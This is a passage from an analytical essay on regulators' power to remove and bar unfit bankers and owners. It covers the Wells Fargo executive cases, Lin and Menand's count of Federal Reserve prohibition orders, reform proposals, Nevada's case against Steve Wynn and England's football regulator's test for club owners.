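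The auditors replied that checking a business is different from running it. They relied on *Grant Thornton v. OCC* (2008), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned sanctions against an outside accounting firm because the firm had examined a bank's records without taking part in its affairs. Hsu said internal auditors are different because they recommend changes to management and go to the board's audit committee if management leaves the bank exposed to too much risk. The distinction is sensible, since the directors of a huge bank depend on internal auditors to learn what is happening in the branches. But the auditors appealed to the court that had decided *Grant Thornton*, so the OCC could not be sure of winning.

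The auditors said the OCC had sued too late over conduct that began in 2013. Hsu answered that the bank's first loss came on 8 September 2016, when it agreed to pay the $186 million, so the charges of January 2020 were within the five-year limit. If fines are the main loss, a regulator that relies on loss to the bank may have to wait until the government has punished the bank before it can punish the executives. For a ban, it can avoid the wait by relying on harm to depositors. Hsu found such harm in fees, damaged credit scores and misuse of personal information.

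### Why no court ruled

The three contested cases took almost exactly five years from charges to a final decision. McNeil held a 38-day hearing that ended in January 2022 and produced more than 10,000 pages of transcript. The executives then sent the Comptroller over 6,000 pages of objections. Wells Fargo's insurance paid for their defense, which American Banker estimated may have cost more than $100 million, an amount few small-town bankers could afford.

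During the case, the OCC also doubled the fine it sought from Russ Anderson and more than tripled the one it sought from Julian. Russ Anderson accused the agency of punishing her for insisting on a hearing. Hsu accepted the increase because new evidence had emerged, including more than 18 million accounts in which no customer had ever made a transaction.

Hsu issued his decisions on 14 January 2025, six days before a new administration took office. Russ Anderson petitioned the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit the next day. In April the OCC (2025) settled with the auditors for a combined $150,000, less than 2 percent of what Hsu had ordered them to pay. Both auditors said they were settling to avoid further legal costs, and neither admitted the allegations, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025).

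Russ Anderson's case ended shortly before the Eighth Circuit was due to hear it. The OCC's enforcement database lists her ban as ending on 22 October 2025. The new consent order essentially replaced the January one, according to RegReport's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025). She paid nothing and may work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of the order. She was 67 by then and said she had retired.

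Her lawyers said the OCC had finally understood that its case had no merit. McNeil, who has also retired, suggested that the agency did not expect the appeals courts to support it. The OCC insisted that every action had been warranted and pointed out that Russ Anderson had lost millions of dollars in pay.

McNeil's explanation is plausible, though the OCC still had some chance of winning. About six weeks before Russ Anderson's ban ended, the Fifth Circuit had rejected the demand for a jury in *Ortega*, but that ruling did not bind the Eighth Circuit. The record had other weaknesses. Hsu conceded that many of the complaints about McNeil's written decisions had merit, and he gave little weight to the examiners' expert reports because the OCC's own lawyers had drafted much of them. The change of leadership may also have mattered, since President Trump's choice for Comptroller, Jonathan Gould,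 took over in July 2025. Giving up both a $10 million fine and a lifetime ban suggests that the agency badly wanted to avoid a ruling, though none of this establishes that the charges were false.

As a result, no appeals court has decided whether poor oversight at Wells Fargo justified a ban. The two surviving bans set no precedent either, because Stumpf and Tolstedt agreed to them.

### Barred after they had left

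Stumpf, the former chairman and chief executive of one of the country's largest banks, accepted a lifetime ban and a large personal fine from the OCC. Retirement did not protect him, since the six-year limit had not run out. Other bank executives have good reason to take his case seriously, even if they doubt that the OCC could have won at a hearing.

Stumpf's ban came more than three years after he retired, and Tolstedt's came three years after that. The OCC did not remove any of the five executives from office. Stumpf stepped down a few weeks after senators questioned him in public about the fake accounts, and the bank itself fired Russ Anderson. By the time the OCC acted, customers had already paid the fees and thousands of branch employees had lost their jobs. The bans could keep the executives from running another bank and deter others, but they came too late to protect Wells Fargo's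 customers.

The law did not require the OCC to wait so long. In 2015 it could have charged an executive on the ground that depositors might be harmed, and suspended that person during the case. It would still have needed proof of dishonesty or disregard, and much of that proof was in internal emails and the memories of people who had little reason to volunteer it. If Hsu's findings are right, Russ Anderson was also misleading the examiners who might have uncovered it. These obstacles help explain why the OCC did not act in 2015, but they are a weaker excuse after September 2016, when the bank had paid the fine and the scandal was public.

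The Federal Reserve moved faster against the company. In 2018 it capped Wells Fargo's size until the bank improved its governance and risk management, which did not require proving what any particular executive had known. It lifted the cap in 2025 and ended the rest of the action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, 2026).

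## How often the power is used, and against whom

Most of the people regulators bar from banking are tellers, loan officers and branch managers, far less prominent than Calcutt, De La Fuente or Stumpf. They had usually left their banks before the regulator acted. The fullest evidence comes from *The Banker Removal Power*, which collects the Federal Reserve's orders from 1989 to 2019.

### Counting the Federal Reserve's orders

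The Federal Reserve disclosed almost nothing about its enforcement before 1989, when Congress required the bank regulators to publish their final orders. The Fed now keeps a public database, but many entries from before 1997 lack the order. Lin and Menand requested the missing orders under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained all but two. They excluded 50 actions that involved foreign banks or people living abroad, which left 190.

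The researchers assigned each order one main type of misconduct and matched the order with the bank's financial reports. If the Federal Reserve had suspended someone and later barred them for the same conduct, the researchers counted only the suspension. They also excluded notices that only opened a case. Choosing the main type took some judgement, because embezzlers often falsify records too. The researchers filled gaps from news reports and lawsuits, but the person's role was still unclear for ten orders, and the misconduct was unclear for sixteen.

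The study's best-known figures are based on different totals. Its average of 7.2 actions a year comes from 289 orders over the forty years from 1980 to 2019, although the article's introduction gives the period as 31 years. For the 31 years from 1989, the 190 domestic orders average 6.1 a year, or 7.7 with the foreign cases included. The study also found that 91 percent of orders barred people who no longer worked at a bank. That share represents 170 permanent bans out of 187 orders, a total that excludes three appraisers, who were neither current nor former staff. Adding three suspensions of people who had already left raises the share to 92.5 percent.

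Only 14 of the 187 orders affected someone who was still connected with a bank. Seven were removals, the latest in 2001. The other seven were suspensions, most of them after a criminal indictment. One of the suspensions, in 2004, was of a controlling shareholder alleged to be a front man for organized crime.

The Federal Reserve forced out one sitting chief executive after 2001, but under a different law. In 2009 it ordered Orion Bank to dismiss Jerry Williams, its chairman and chief executive, under 12 USC 1831o, which applies to banks that are badly short of capital. It barred him under section 8(e) in 2012, after he had left. Lin and Menand checked all 58 directives the Federal Reserve had issued under section 1831o since 1999 and found no other dismissal.

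### From bank presidents to tellers

In the early 1990s the Federal Reserve mostly pursued the people who ran banks. By the 2000s it mostly pursued their junior employees.

| Person's position | 1989–1998 | 1999–2008 | 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executives and directors | 35 | 12 | 17 |
| Lower-level employees | 15 | 41 | 51 |
| Others, or role unclear | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| All domestic orders | 67 | 55 | 68 |

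The change looks sharper in the article's introduction, which reports that over 75 percent of domestic orders between 1989 and 1993 targeted presidents, chief executives, chairmen and directors. In the five years to 2019, 72 percent barred low- and mid-level staff whom their banks had already dismissed. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the later one counts only people who were both junior and already dismissed. The ten-year totals are a fairer comparison, and they show that the share of orders against leaders stopped falling after 2008.

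Missing information about people's roles in the older orders cannot explain the shift toward junior employees. Even if all ten people with unclear roles were junior employees barred in the first decade, junior employees would account for only 25 of that decade's 67 orders, or 37 percent, compared with 75 percent later.

Changes in the banking industry explain part of this pattern. More than 1,200 insured institutions failed between 1987 and 1989, so regulators in the early 1990s had many failed banks to investigate. In the last period, 41 percent of the orders were against people from two large banks, Wells Fargo and Regions. The Federal Reserve barred sixteen Wells Fargo employees, none ranked above branch manager, in 2009 and 2010 for inventing income documents for mortgage borrowers. It barred twelve people from Regions between 2014 and 2019.

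The few leaders the Federal Reserve barred came almost entirely from small banks. Of the 64 senior executives and directors in the table, 60 worked at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Three of the roughly four at larger banks were Regions executives who had deliberately misclassified bad loans. A small bank's president often approves loans himself, as Calcutt did, while several layers of managers separate a large bank's chief executive from an employee who falsifies a form.

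This does not mean that the Federal Reserve singles out small banks, since in a typical year it acted against someone at fewer than 0.2 percent of them, a lower rate than for large banks. However, Lin and Menand calculated that rate from all insured banks, including thousands that other agencies supervise, so it understates the risk at the small banks that the Federal Reserve supervises.

Some people were banned for very minor misconduct. Kenneth Coleman stole $2,570 from one bank and $810 from another, and received the same industry-wide ban as people who had ruined a bank. Regulators also treated currency traders accused of colluding in private chatrooms unevenly. A jury acquitted Christopher Ashton of Barclays, Rohan Ramchandani of Citigroup and Richard Usher of JPMorgan Chase. By the time the study appeared in 2022, regulators had barred Ashton but not the other two, who had worked for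 American banks.

### Three cases about poor oversight

The most common reason for an order was embezzlement or other misuse of funds. Lin and Menand found only three orders for failed supervision, and two of them came from the same scandal.

In 2002 Allfirst Financial, the American subsidiary of an Irish bank, revealed that a currency trader had hidden $691 million in losses. An investigation concluded that his supervisors, the treasurer David Cronin and the senior vice president Robert Ray, had not known of the deception or taken part in it. The Federal Reserve still barred both men in 2006. The third order, in 2019, barred Adam Koontz, a former chief financial officer and director of Fayette County Bank. The Federal Reserve's reasons included his failure to "properly supervise the lending practices of subordinate employees".

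According to the study's introduction, the other 187 orders all targeted people who took part directly in unlawful activity. That claim is too strong, because the authors could not tell what the misconduct was in sixteen cases. Even if a few of those cases concerned supervision, orders concerning supervision would still be rare.

The Allfirst orders suggest that the present law can reach a manager who did not know what his subordinate was doing. In January 2020 the Federal Reserve also barred Andrea Vella, a senior Goldman Sachs banker in Asia, for failing to make sure that colleagues fully reviewed a risky transaction. It did not allege that he knew of the fraud connected with the transaction. But he had helped to structure the deal, so he was closer to the problem than most chief executives would be.

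More often, the Federal Reserve fined the company. At Hinsdale Bank & Trust in Illinois, the chief financial officer, Michelle Kennedy, used improper accounting to hide an unexplained $2.7 million difference in the books. An internal audit committee had known about the difference since at least 2008 but did not investigate until 2015. The Federal Reserve barred Kennedy and fined the bank and its parent $1 million, but took no action against the committee's members.

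### Recent counts

The Federal Reserve uses the power less than the other agencies. According to figures Lin and Menand cite from the agencies' inspectors general, the FDIC issued orders against 86 people connected with failed banks between January 2008 and September 2013. The OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then oversaw savings associations, issued 19 each, and the Federal Reserve issued four. The Federal Reserve's shift from presidents to tellers may therefore not hold for the FDIC and the OCC, whose older orders nobody has studied in the same way.

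The agencies' published totals are also hard to compare. The FDIC's *Annual Report 2024* combines notices, which start a case, with consent orders, which end one. The OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* lists notices separately and covers a fiscal year that ends in September.

| Agency and year | Orders | Notices | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC, 2022 | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| FDIC, 2023 | 39 | 4 | 43 |
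| FDIC, 2024 | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| OCC, fiscal 2025 | 40 | Listed separately | 40 |
| Federal Reserve, 2019 (domestic) | 16 | Left out | 16 |

At the FDIC, consent orders made up 101 of the 112 actions over three years, so about nine in ten people settled without a hearing. The FDIC's table has no line for bans that its board imposes after a contested case, such as Bonan's in December 2024. His case presumably entered the count in 2021, when the FDIC charged him. The 2024 total of 41 is therefore not the number of people the agency barred that year.

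The OCC supervised 1,037 institutions at the end of September 2025, so its 40 orders come to 3.9 per hundred institutions. The FDIC supervises more than twice as many banks, most of them small, so its 37 consent orders in 2024 come to fewer than two per hundred. These rates are a poor guide to an individual banker's chances of a ban, because one national bank may have fifty employees and another two hundred thousand. Orders are very rare relative to the number of employees. Banks and holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve employed about 2.77 million people on average in the years before the study, so even the 16 orders of 2019 amount to about six per million employees.

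Lin and Menand also point out that federal courts convicted between 421 and 599 people of bank fraud each year from 2015 to 2019. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because bank fraud includes fraud by customers and outsiders as well as by people who work at the bank.

The FDIC did not suspend or remove anyone on the basis of a criminal charge from 2022 through 2024. It formally refused only one of the 45 change-in-control notices it received in those years, although buyers who expect a refusal may withdraw. The OCC fined only two individuals in fiscal 2025, and the total matches its settlement with the Wells Fargo auditors. It issued 40 bans that year, compared with 25 formal actions against banks.

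### Who is barred now

Recent orders mostly continue the pattern that Lin and Menand found. In September 2025 the OCC barred five people, all former employees of TD Bank, Wells Fargo or PNC, according to GRC Report's *OCC’s September Enforcement Actions Put the Spotlight on Bank Staff Misconduct* (2025). Two had together stolen more than $40,000 from cash machines at Wells Fargo branches, and two cases involved fraud in a pandemic loan programme.

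The FDIC issued five bans in October 2025, four of them against people connected with Truist, a large bank based in North Carolina (FDIC, 2025). It issued two in November (Orrick, *FDIC publishes November 2025 enforcement actions*, 2026) and one in February 2026 (FDIC, 2026). In May 2026 it barred another person connected with Truist, Brandon Emrick, and ordered him to pay restitution (FDIC, 2026).

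Regulators still bar the heads of small banks that fail. Danny Seibel ran the First National Bank of Lindsay in Oklahoma, which had about $108 million in assets when the OCC closed it in October 2024. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $42 million. Seibel pleaded guilty to bank fraud, and the OCC barred him in June 2026, according to Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order* (2026). The order probably adds little, since 12 USC 1829 automatically bars people with such convictions.

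### The case for using the power more

Bans on dismissed tellers are useful to other banks, which might otherwise unknowingly hire a thief. But a government list of people not to hire is a modest use of a power that Congress created in 1933 to control the people who ran banks. *The Banker Removal Power* argues for returning to that purpose.

A bank's shareholders keep the profit when a big risk pays off, but the deposit insurance fund, other banks and the wider economy bear much of the loss when it goes badly wrong. Shareholders therefore have reason to want more risk than is good for the public, and a chief executive who serves them faithfully may endanger the bank.

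Two studies give this argument some support. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found in 2012 that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the 2008 financial crisis. Deniz Anginer and colleagues found in 2018 that large American banks took on more risk after new stock exchange rules made them add independent directors. If these findings hold, making managers more accountable to shareholders would not make banks safer and might make them riskier.

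Lin and Menand think limits on what banks may do are not enough either, because bankers find ways around them. Most banks met or exceeded the highest capital requirements shortly before the crisis. An executive who knew a regulator might remove him for reckless management would have a personal reason to consider the public's losses, even where no rule covered the risk.

This account of bankers' incentives is plausible, but the study measured only how often the Federal Reserve acted, not whether banks became safer as a result. The Federal Reserve averaged eleven orders a year between 1984 and 1988, nearly all against officers and directors, and banks still failed in large numbers. The orders may still have helped, since regulators bring more cases when more banks are in trouble, but the failures suggest that removing individual bankers cannot do much about an industry-wide crisis.

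Lin and Menand offer several explanations for the regulators' caution. Senior executives can often deny knowing the details, and a case against one of them costs far more than a case against a teller. Supervisors also hesitate to end someone's career, and they may have their own failures to hide. In December 2014 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco appointed Stumpf to represent it on a national advisory council, when customers' complaints about fake accounts were already public. A lawyer defending a bank's chief executive would be sure to bring up facts like these.

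### Threats and early dismissals

The figures may understate the power's effect because they omit bankers who leave before an order is issued. J. Charles Partee, a Federal Reserve governor, told Congress in 1984 that bankers usually resigned once the agency began or even planned a case against them. The Fort Smith president who sold his stock in 1952 did much the same. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the OCC had "effectively forced out" two top Wells Fargo executives in 2018 by sending them private rebukes.

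There is probably much truth in this, so the number of orders understates the regulators' influence over senior bankers. But Partee was speaking when the Federal Reserve regularly brought cases against bank leaders. A threat is less convincing if the agency has not carried it out at a large bank for decades. A banker who resigns under pressure can also take a job at another bank, and the Federal Reserve has six years to stop him. If private threats were removing many unfit leaders, one would expect more orders to follow their resignations.

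A banker threatened with removal also has none of the safeguards that Calcutt and Bonan could use. The official does not have to prove misconduct, the banker gets no hearing, and no court reviews the result. In 2008, according to a press account that Lin and Menand cite, federal officials threatened to remove Bank of America's board and management if the bank backed out of buying Merrill Lynch, a failing investment bank. Declining to buy a company is hard to describe as misconduct under section 8(e), even if the purchase would be good for the country.

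Another reply is that a bank's own board will usually act first. This explains the cases against junior staff well. When SunTrust discovered that Roslyn Terry had stolen $21,200 while working as a teller, it fired her, and the Federal Reserve had only the ban left to impose. Boards dismiss many executives too. In a 2008 study, Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that 92 percent of executives whom public filings identified as responsible for false financial statements lost their jobs.

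But those executives had already been publicly exposed. A board has less reason to dismiss a chief executive whose risks are still making money, which is when removal would protect depositors most. The reply fails completely for an owner who chooses the directors. De La Fuente's board could not have dismissed him as a shareholder, and his family held enough stock to replace any director who tried to push him out of the bank.

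### Shorter bans

Supervisors have told inspectors general that they want strong evidence before seeking a lifetime ban because it takes away a person's livelihood. This caution is understandable, but the law does not require every ban to last for life. In 1981 the Federal Reserve barred a president only from his own bank, and in 1985 it barred several people from banking for two or three years. Every permanent order in the later dataset, however, used the same sweeping terms.

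Lin and Menand want the Federal Reserve to return to more varied prohibition orders, which it could do without a new law. An order could limit the size of bank where a person may work, or bar them only from lending or senior management. Lin and Menand expect supervisors to act more often if the penalty fits the misconduct, and they would keep lifetime bans for serious cases such as lying to regulators.

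Time-limited bans are the most practical of the proposals. A five-year ban on holding a senior post might have suited Russ Anderson better than either outcome she faced, a lifetime ban or no ban, and might have given the OCC a settlement it did not have to abandon so completely. Short bans would work less well against a majority owner, who could keep his shares, wait out a two-year ban and return to the bank with the same votes.

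### Making failed oversight a ground for removal

The other proposal would require an act of Congress. Lin and Menand argue that a single test of culpability makes sense for a teller but not for a chief executive, whose job is to make sure he hears about other people's problems. They would let regulators remove senior executives and directors who supervised the bank through inadequate arrangements, whether or not they knew of any wrongdoing. The agency would ask whether an executive had set up ways for staff to report bad news upward, and how he responded when they did.

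Under such a rule, Hsu could have barred Russ Anderson for her weak controls alone. The rule would also remove an executive's incentive to avoid learning too much, which gives him some protection under present law.

Corporate lawyers have a serious objection based on *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware decision. Under *Caremark*, shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight must show that the directors set up no reporting system at all or consciously ignored the one they had. Courts demand this much because a company has to decide how much to spend on controls, and a judge who knows about the disaster can easily say it should have spent more. Lin and Menand answer that *Caremark* relies on directors' loyalty to shareholders, and that at a bank that loyalty is the source of the problem. They add that regulators already judge banks' risk controls and set capital levels case by case.

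That answer justifies holding bankers to a stricter standard than other directors, but the study does not define adequate supervision. Without a clearer definition, an agency could remove a chief executive after a loss because the agency would have organized the bank differently. The Senate Banking Committee feared something close to this in 1966. Written duties like those of Russ Anderson and Leuthe would reduce the risk.

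### Proposals to narrow and widen the power

Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed in the spring of 2023, and the FDIC recorded about $41 billion in provisions for insurance losses that year. In June, the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 to approve the RECOUP Act, which would have let regulators remove and bar senior executives who failed in their responsibility for a bank's governance, operations, risk or finances. The bill had support from both parties, but that Congress ended without passing it.

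In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" for all their enforcement powers under section 8, including removal. Horne's 1966 definition covers conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and creates an abnormal risk of loss or damage. The proposal would keep the first requirement but replace the second. The conduct must have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continued, to cause such harm or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

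The proposed wording would have little effect on cases like Terry's, because theft breaks the law and the agency does not need to call it an unsafe practice. De La Fuente's silence about the land would still breach his fiduciary duty. Calcutt would have a stronger argument that the Bedrock deal was too small to threaten his bank. The FDIC could reply that the deal hid the condition of a much larger debt, and could still rely on the breach of fiduciary duty.

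The change would matter most for an honest executive who takes reckless risks but breaks no specific rule. The regulator's best ground for acting against such a person is often an unsafe practice, and under the proposed definition the regulator could not use that ground until material harm was likely. A banker like Walter Cosgriff would be even harder to remove than Cosgriff was in 1950.

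## Steve Wynn and English football clubs: regimes that test sitting owners

US bank regulators who distrust a sitting owner can do little until they can prove misconduct. Nevada's casino regulators can judge more broadly whether an owner is suitable to be in the business, even years after approving him. Since 2025 a new regulator for English football has had a similar power. Nevada tried to use its power against Steve Wynn, the founder of Wynn Resorts, but he had already resigned and sold his shares. The football regulator does not appear to have removed anyone yet, though it may soon have to decide whether to test the owner of Manchester City.

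### Nevada's continuing test of suitability

In Nevada, the Gaming Control Board investigates and files complaints, and a separate Gaming Commission decides them. Certain people in the industry need a "finding of suitability" from the commission (*Nevada Gaming Commission vs. Wynn*, Nevada Supreme Court, 2022). State law requires applicants to prove their good character, honesty and integrity.

So far this resembles change-in-control approval at a bank, but Nevada law also lets the commission revoke a finding of suitability later "for any cause deemed reasonable". When Wynn challenged the commission's authority, its chairman, Tony Alamo, claimed "full and absolute power and authority" to discipline anyone it had found suitable, according to The Nevada Independent's *Gaming Commission rejects Wynn's motion to dismiss; matter likely headed to court*. He took those words almost directly from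 the statute.

The commission can also set a deadline after which a person it has found unsuitable may no longer hold voting shares in a publicly traded casino company. Section 8(e), by contrast, does not expressly require a barred owner to sell.

### The case against Steve Wynn

In January 2018 a national newspaper published former employees' accusations of sexual misconduct against Wynn. He resigned as chairman and chief executive on 6 February and had sold all his shares by 22 March, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Regulators argue they still have jurisdiction over Steve Wynn* (2022). Wynn, a founder and large shareholder, was out of the company within about two months, and no one had ordered him to leave. The risk to the company's casino licences may have hurried him, though the publicity could have been enough.

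The board did not file its complaint against Wynn until October 2019. Earlier that year, the company had paid a $20 million fine after admitting that it ignored employees' complaints. Stutz's *Steve Wynn to pay a $10M fine to settle a 4-year-old complaint* reports that the board's complaint had five counts and asked the commission to revoke Wynn's finding of suitability. iNFOnews' *Casino mogul Steve Wynn fined $10M to end Nevada fight over claims* quotes the central charge as a "failure to exercise discretion and sound judgment". The board said he had harmed the reputation of Nevada and its gambling industry.

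A bank regulator would have struggled to bring the same case. Harm to an industry's reputation does not by itself satisfy any of the tests in section 8(e). If a bank's chief executive had hidden complaints from his directors and the bank had later lost money as a result, the regulator might have met all the tests. Without the concealment, culpability would have been the hardest test to meet.

Wynn's main defence was that the regulators' authority over him ended when he gave up his posts and his shares. His lawyers argued that the regulators could still discipline the company and its remaining managers. Snyder and Valley's *Court finds state gaming regulators don’t have jurisdiction to discipline Steve Wynn* reports that a district judge, Adriana Escobar, agreed in November 2020.

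The state replied that a finding of suitability does not expire when its holder resigns, and that Wynn's alleged acts dated from when he was running a casino company. The Nevada Independent reported that Chief Justice James Hardesty worried at the hearing that licence holders could escape fines by leaving their jobs. The state had the stronger argument, at least for conduct in office, because if resignation ended every case, the people with most to hide would resign first. Congress had closed the same loophole for bankers in 1989 with the six-year rule.

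The Nevada Supreme Court reversed Escobar's ruling on 31 March 2022 without deciding whether the commission has jurisdiction over people who have left. It held that a court can review only the commission's final order, and the commission had merely refused to dismiss the complaint (Irving, 2022, *Nev. Gaming Comm’n v. Wynn, 138 Nev. Adv. Op. 20*). Wynn stressed in his later answer to the complaint that jurisdiction was still an open question (Nevada Gaming Control Board, *NGC 19 03 Answer*). Cornelius Burgess met the same obstacle when he tried to stop the FDIC's case midway.

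Wynn settled in July 2023, paying $10 million and agreeing never again to be an officer, director, employee or adviser of a Nevada gambling company. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up his right to a public hearing, according to Vixio. The commission approved the deal 4–0, with its chairwoman abstaining because of a conflict of interest. She had worked as a mediator in the state courts, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Casino mogul Steve Wynn fined $10M to end fight over claims*.

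The fine was the largest the commission had ever imposed on an individual, and twenty times the $500,000 that the Las Vegas Sun (2022) had described as a possible penalty a year earlier. The ban probably affected him little, since he was 81 and living in Florida. He may still hold passive stakes of up to 5 percent in companies in Nevada's gambling industry, according to 23ABC's *Steve Wynn agrees to casino ban with $10M misconduct settlement*. That limit is sensible for a former controller because it lets him invest without giving him much influence.

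The case shows that Nevada's law can put great pressure on an owner, but the law's limits remain uncertain. The state never proved its allegations at a hearing, and no court decided whether "reasonable" cause covers this kind of conduct.

### How the football regulator tests a sitting owner

The UK Parliament created the Independent Football Regulator in July 2025, after several English clubs had come close to financial collapse. According to Mondaq's *Football Club Owners Take Heed*, the regulator's test for owners covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a club's shares or votes, has the right to appoint or remove its officers, or has significant influence or control over it, even through companies or trusts. An owner hiding behind a front man like Ghaith Pharaon would therefore still be subject to the test, although the regulator would have to discover him first.

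Under section 34 of the *Football Governance Act 2025*, the regulator can retest a sitting owner only if it has information that gives it "grounds for concern" about whether the owner is fit. It must then notify the owner and the club. These powers took effect partly in December 2025 and fully on 5 May 2026. They cover people who owned their clubs before the law existed as well as those the regulator has approved since.

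Under section 26 of the Act, a fit owner must have "the requisite honesty and integrity" and be financially sound. Directors and senior executives must also be competent. Unlike a buyer, a sitting owner does not have to submit a plan for the club or show that he has enough money to run it (HSF Kramer, *Regulating the beautiful game*). So an incompetent owner may keep his shares if he is honest and financially sound, though he could lose his job as chairman.

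Section 34 treats an owner as unsuitable unless the regulator decides that he is fit. The regulator does not have to prove that he is unfit, so he fails the test if the evidence leaves it unsure about his honesty.

The regulator separately tests whether the owner's wealth is connected to serious crime, and on this test doubt favours him. It needs grounds for suspicion to begin, and after taking reasonable steps to investigate, it can clear him unless it thinks a connection is more likely than not. Parliament apparently wanted firmer evidence before the regulator could link someone's wealth to crime.

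The regulator may not judge character on whatever evidence it likes. Section 37 of the Act lists what it may consider, including:

- criminal convictions and proceedings;
- conduct abroad that would be a serious offence in England and Wales;
- lawsuits and disciplinary action;
- sanctions and bans on entering the UK;
- bankruptcy, and the finances of organisations the person has helped to run.

It must also consider relevant decisions a league has made about the person. It can make rules that add other matters, but those rules cannot allow a finding based solely on someone's connection with a government.

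The list is less protective than it looks. It includes being sued and facing a criminal charge that ended in acquittal. The regulator must still decide how much such events bear on a person's honesty, and two fair-minded officials could easily disagree.

### From a finding to a forced sale

Once the regulator has found a sitting owner unsuitable, section 39 of the Act requires it to direct him to take all reasonable steps to stop being an owner by a deadline. Before doing so, it must consult him, the club and the league. It may also forbid him to vote his shares, hire or dismiss staff, or change the club's corporate structure while he remains an owner. If these restrictions would leave the club unable to function, the regulator can appoint a temporary officer.

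If an owner still refuses to go, the regulator can force him out with an ownership removal order under section 43 of the Act. The order can appoint trustees to act on his behalf and arrange a sale. The regulator must approve the sale, so the trustees cannot transfer the club to a buyer who has not passed the test. The regulator can make the order against a sitting owner who failed under section 34 only if he has, without a reasonable excuse, defied a direction or obstructed a temporary officer. Lewis Silkin's *The Football Governance Act 2025* (2026) rightly calls the order a last resort.

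Section 38 of the Act also lets the regulator disqualify him from owning any other regulated club, indefinitely if necessary. The disqualification resembles a prohibition order, except that it follows from a finding about his suitability.

The owner can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. Under section 85 of the Act, a finding that a sitting owner is unsuitable gets a full appeal, as does a disqualification. The tribunal decides the merits and can replace the regulator's decision with its own. A US appeals court would usually ask only whether the evidence supported the agency's findings and whether the agency had applied the law correctly. A full appeal is a sensible check on a test that leaves so much to the regulator's judgement. Removal orders are not among the decisions listed for full appeal, so the tribunal would at most ask whether the regulator had acted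 lawfully.

An appeal does not suspend the finding unless the tribunal says so. This matters more in football than in banking because a forced sale is harder to undo than a ban. The OCC could lift Claudia Russ Anderson's ban nine months after imposing it, but an owner who won his appeal after trustees had sold the club would probably not get it back. The regulator could avoid the problem by setting a long deadline for the sale and freezing the owner's votes in the meantime.

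### Manchester City and the claim of "absolute power"

By late November 2026 the regulator was testing new owners. It approved Tim Leiweke and Francesca Bodie at Bolton Wanderers, finding them honest, financially sound and able to supply enough money (Gallagher, 2026, *Regulator clears Leiweke and Bodie's Bolton investment*). It does not appear to have completed a test of a sitting owner.

Manchester City could become the first big case. An independent commission found that the club had broken Premier League financial rules over nine seasons (between 2009 and 2018, according to Sports Illustrated's *‘Absolute Power’*), using "sham" contracts to inflate its revenue and cut its costs by more than £900 million in total. The club's majority owner is an investment company belonging to Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, vice president of the United Arab Emirates. City has appealed, and the outcome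 is due by 23 January 2027.

The regulator's chair, David Kogan, said in October that it had "absolute power" to make an owner leave, according to The Straits Times' *Football regulator has ‘absolute power’ to force Man City owners to sell*. This is an exaggeration, because the regulator needs grounds for concern, must consider the evidence on the statutory list, and its decisions can be appealed on the merits. Kogan was more careful in the same interview, saying that it would be "a colossal mistake" for the regulator to start before Manchester City's appeal had ended.

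The commission ruled on the club, but the football regulator judges individuals, so it would need to connect the contracts with Sheikh Mansour's own honesty or integrity. *Kogan pledges independence as City ownership scrutiny looms* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the commission found some of the arrangements concealed funding from the owner. That finding gives the regulator a starting point, but money from an owner's company does not show what the owner knew. He could plausibly say that he left the contracts to executives, much as James Leuthe said he had no role in his bank's lending.

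The age of the conduct would matter less than it does under section 8(e). The five-year time limit ruled out one of Roque De La Fuente's loans, but section 37 sets no limit on how far back an owner's conduct can be considered. It is fair to ask what an owner's past shows about his honesty today, but without a time limit he may never be sure that an old scandal can no longer count against him.

City's public objections concern the league's case, not the regulator's powers. Infostart's *Akár diplomáciai feszültséget is kelthet a Manchester City körüli botrány* (2026) reports that the club says the verdict contains obvious errors of law, principle and fact. Goal's *After the Premier League's condemnation* reports that the club's chief executive, Ferran Soriano, called the case a "false accusation" and accused the league of relying on conspiracy theories. If the appeal succeeds, the regulator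 will lose much of the evidence it would probably use.

The case has also become a diplomatic matter. Sports Illustrated's *England's Soccer Regulator Has a Serious Warning for Man City* mentions reported threats from the Emirates to withdraw other UK investments. Kogan told members of Parliament that his staff had the "stomach" for a fight with the club, and he has promised to resign if ministers interfere. His promise is reassuring about his own independence, but if he resigned, ministers could still appoint a more pliable successor.

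### When the owner is also paying the bills

Some critics think the football regulator will do too little. Fair Game, a group that campaigns for better-run clubs, wants it to look closely at existing owners as well as buyers. Fair Game's chief executive, Niall Couper, pointed to Sheffield Wednesday in CNA's *New regulator could remove 'rogue' owners faster, says Fair Game*.

Dejphon Chansiri led a group that bought Sheffield Wednesday in 2015 and at first invested heavily. The club later failed to pay players and staff, and fans boycotted matches to drive him out. He put it into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2025. The league deducted eighteen points in total, and Wednesday were relegated earlier in the season than any previous club in that division. The league then barred Chansiri from owning or running its clubs for three years, acting after the damage was done, as regulators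 do in most bans on bankers.

The new test might have helped, because the regulator can consider an organisation's finances when judging the person who runs it. But ordering Chansiri to leave earlier would not have paid the players. A £47.8 million takeover fell through in February 2026. The next bidders risked a fifteen-point penalty if they did not pay the club's creditors, including Chansiri, who was owed £15 million. Couper suggests that the regulator hold money to cover a club's debts while it changes hands. Something like this seems necessary wherever the unfit owner is also the main source of cash.

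### The same question at British banks

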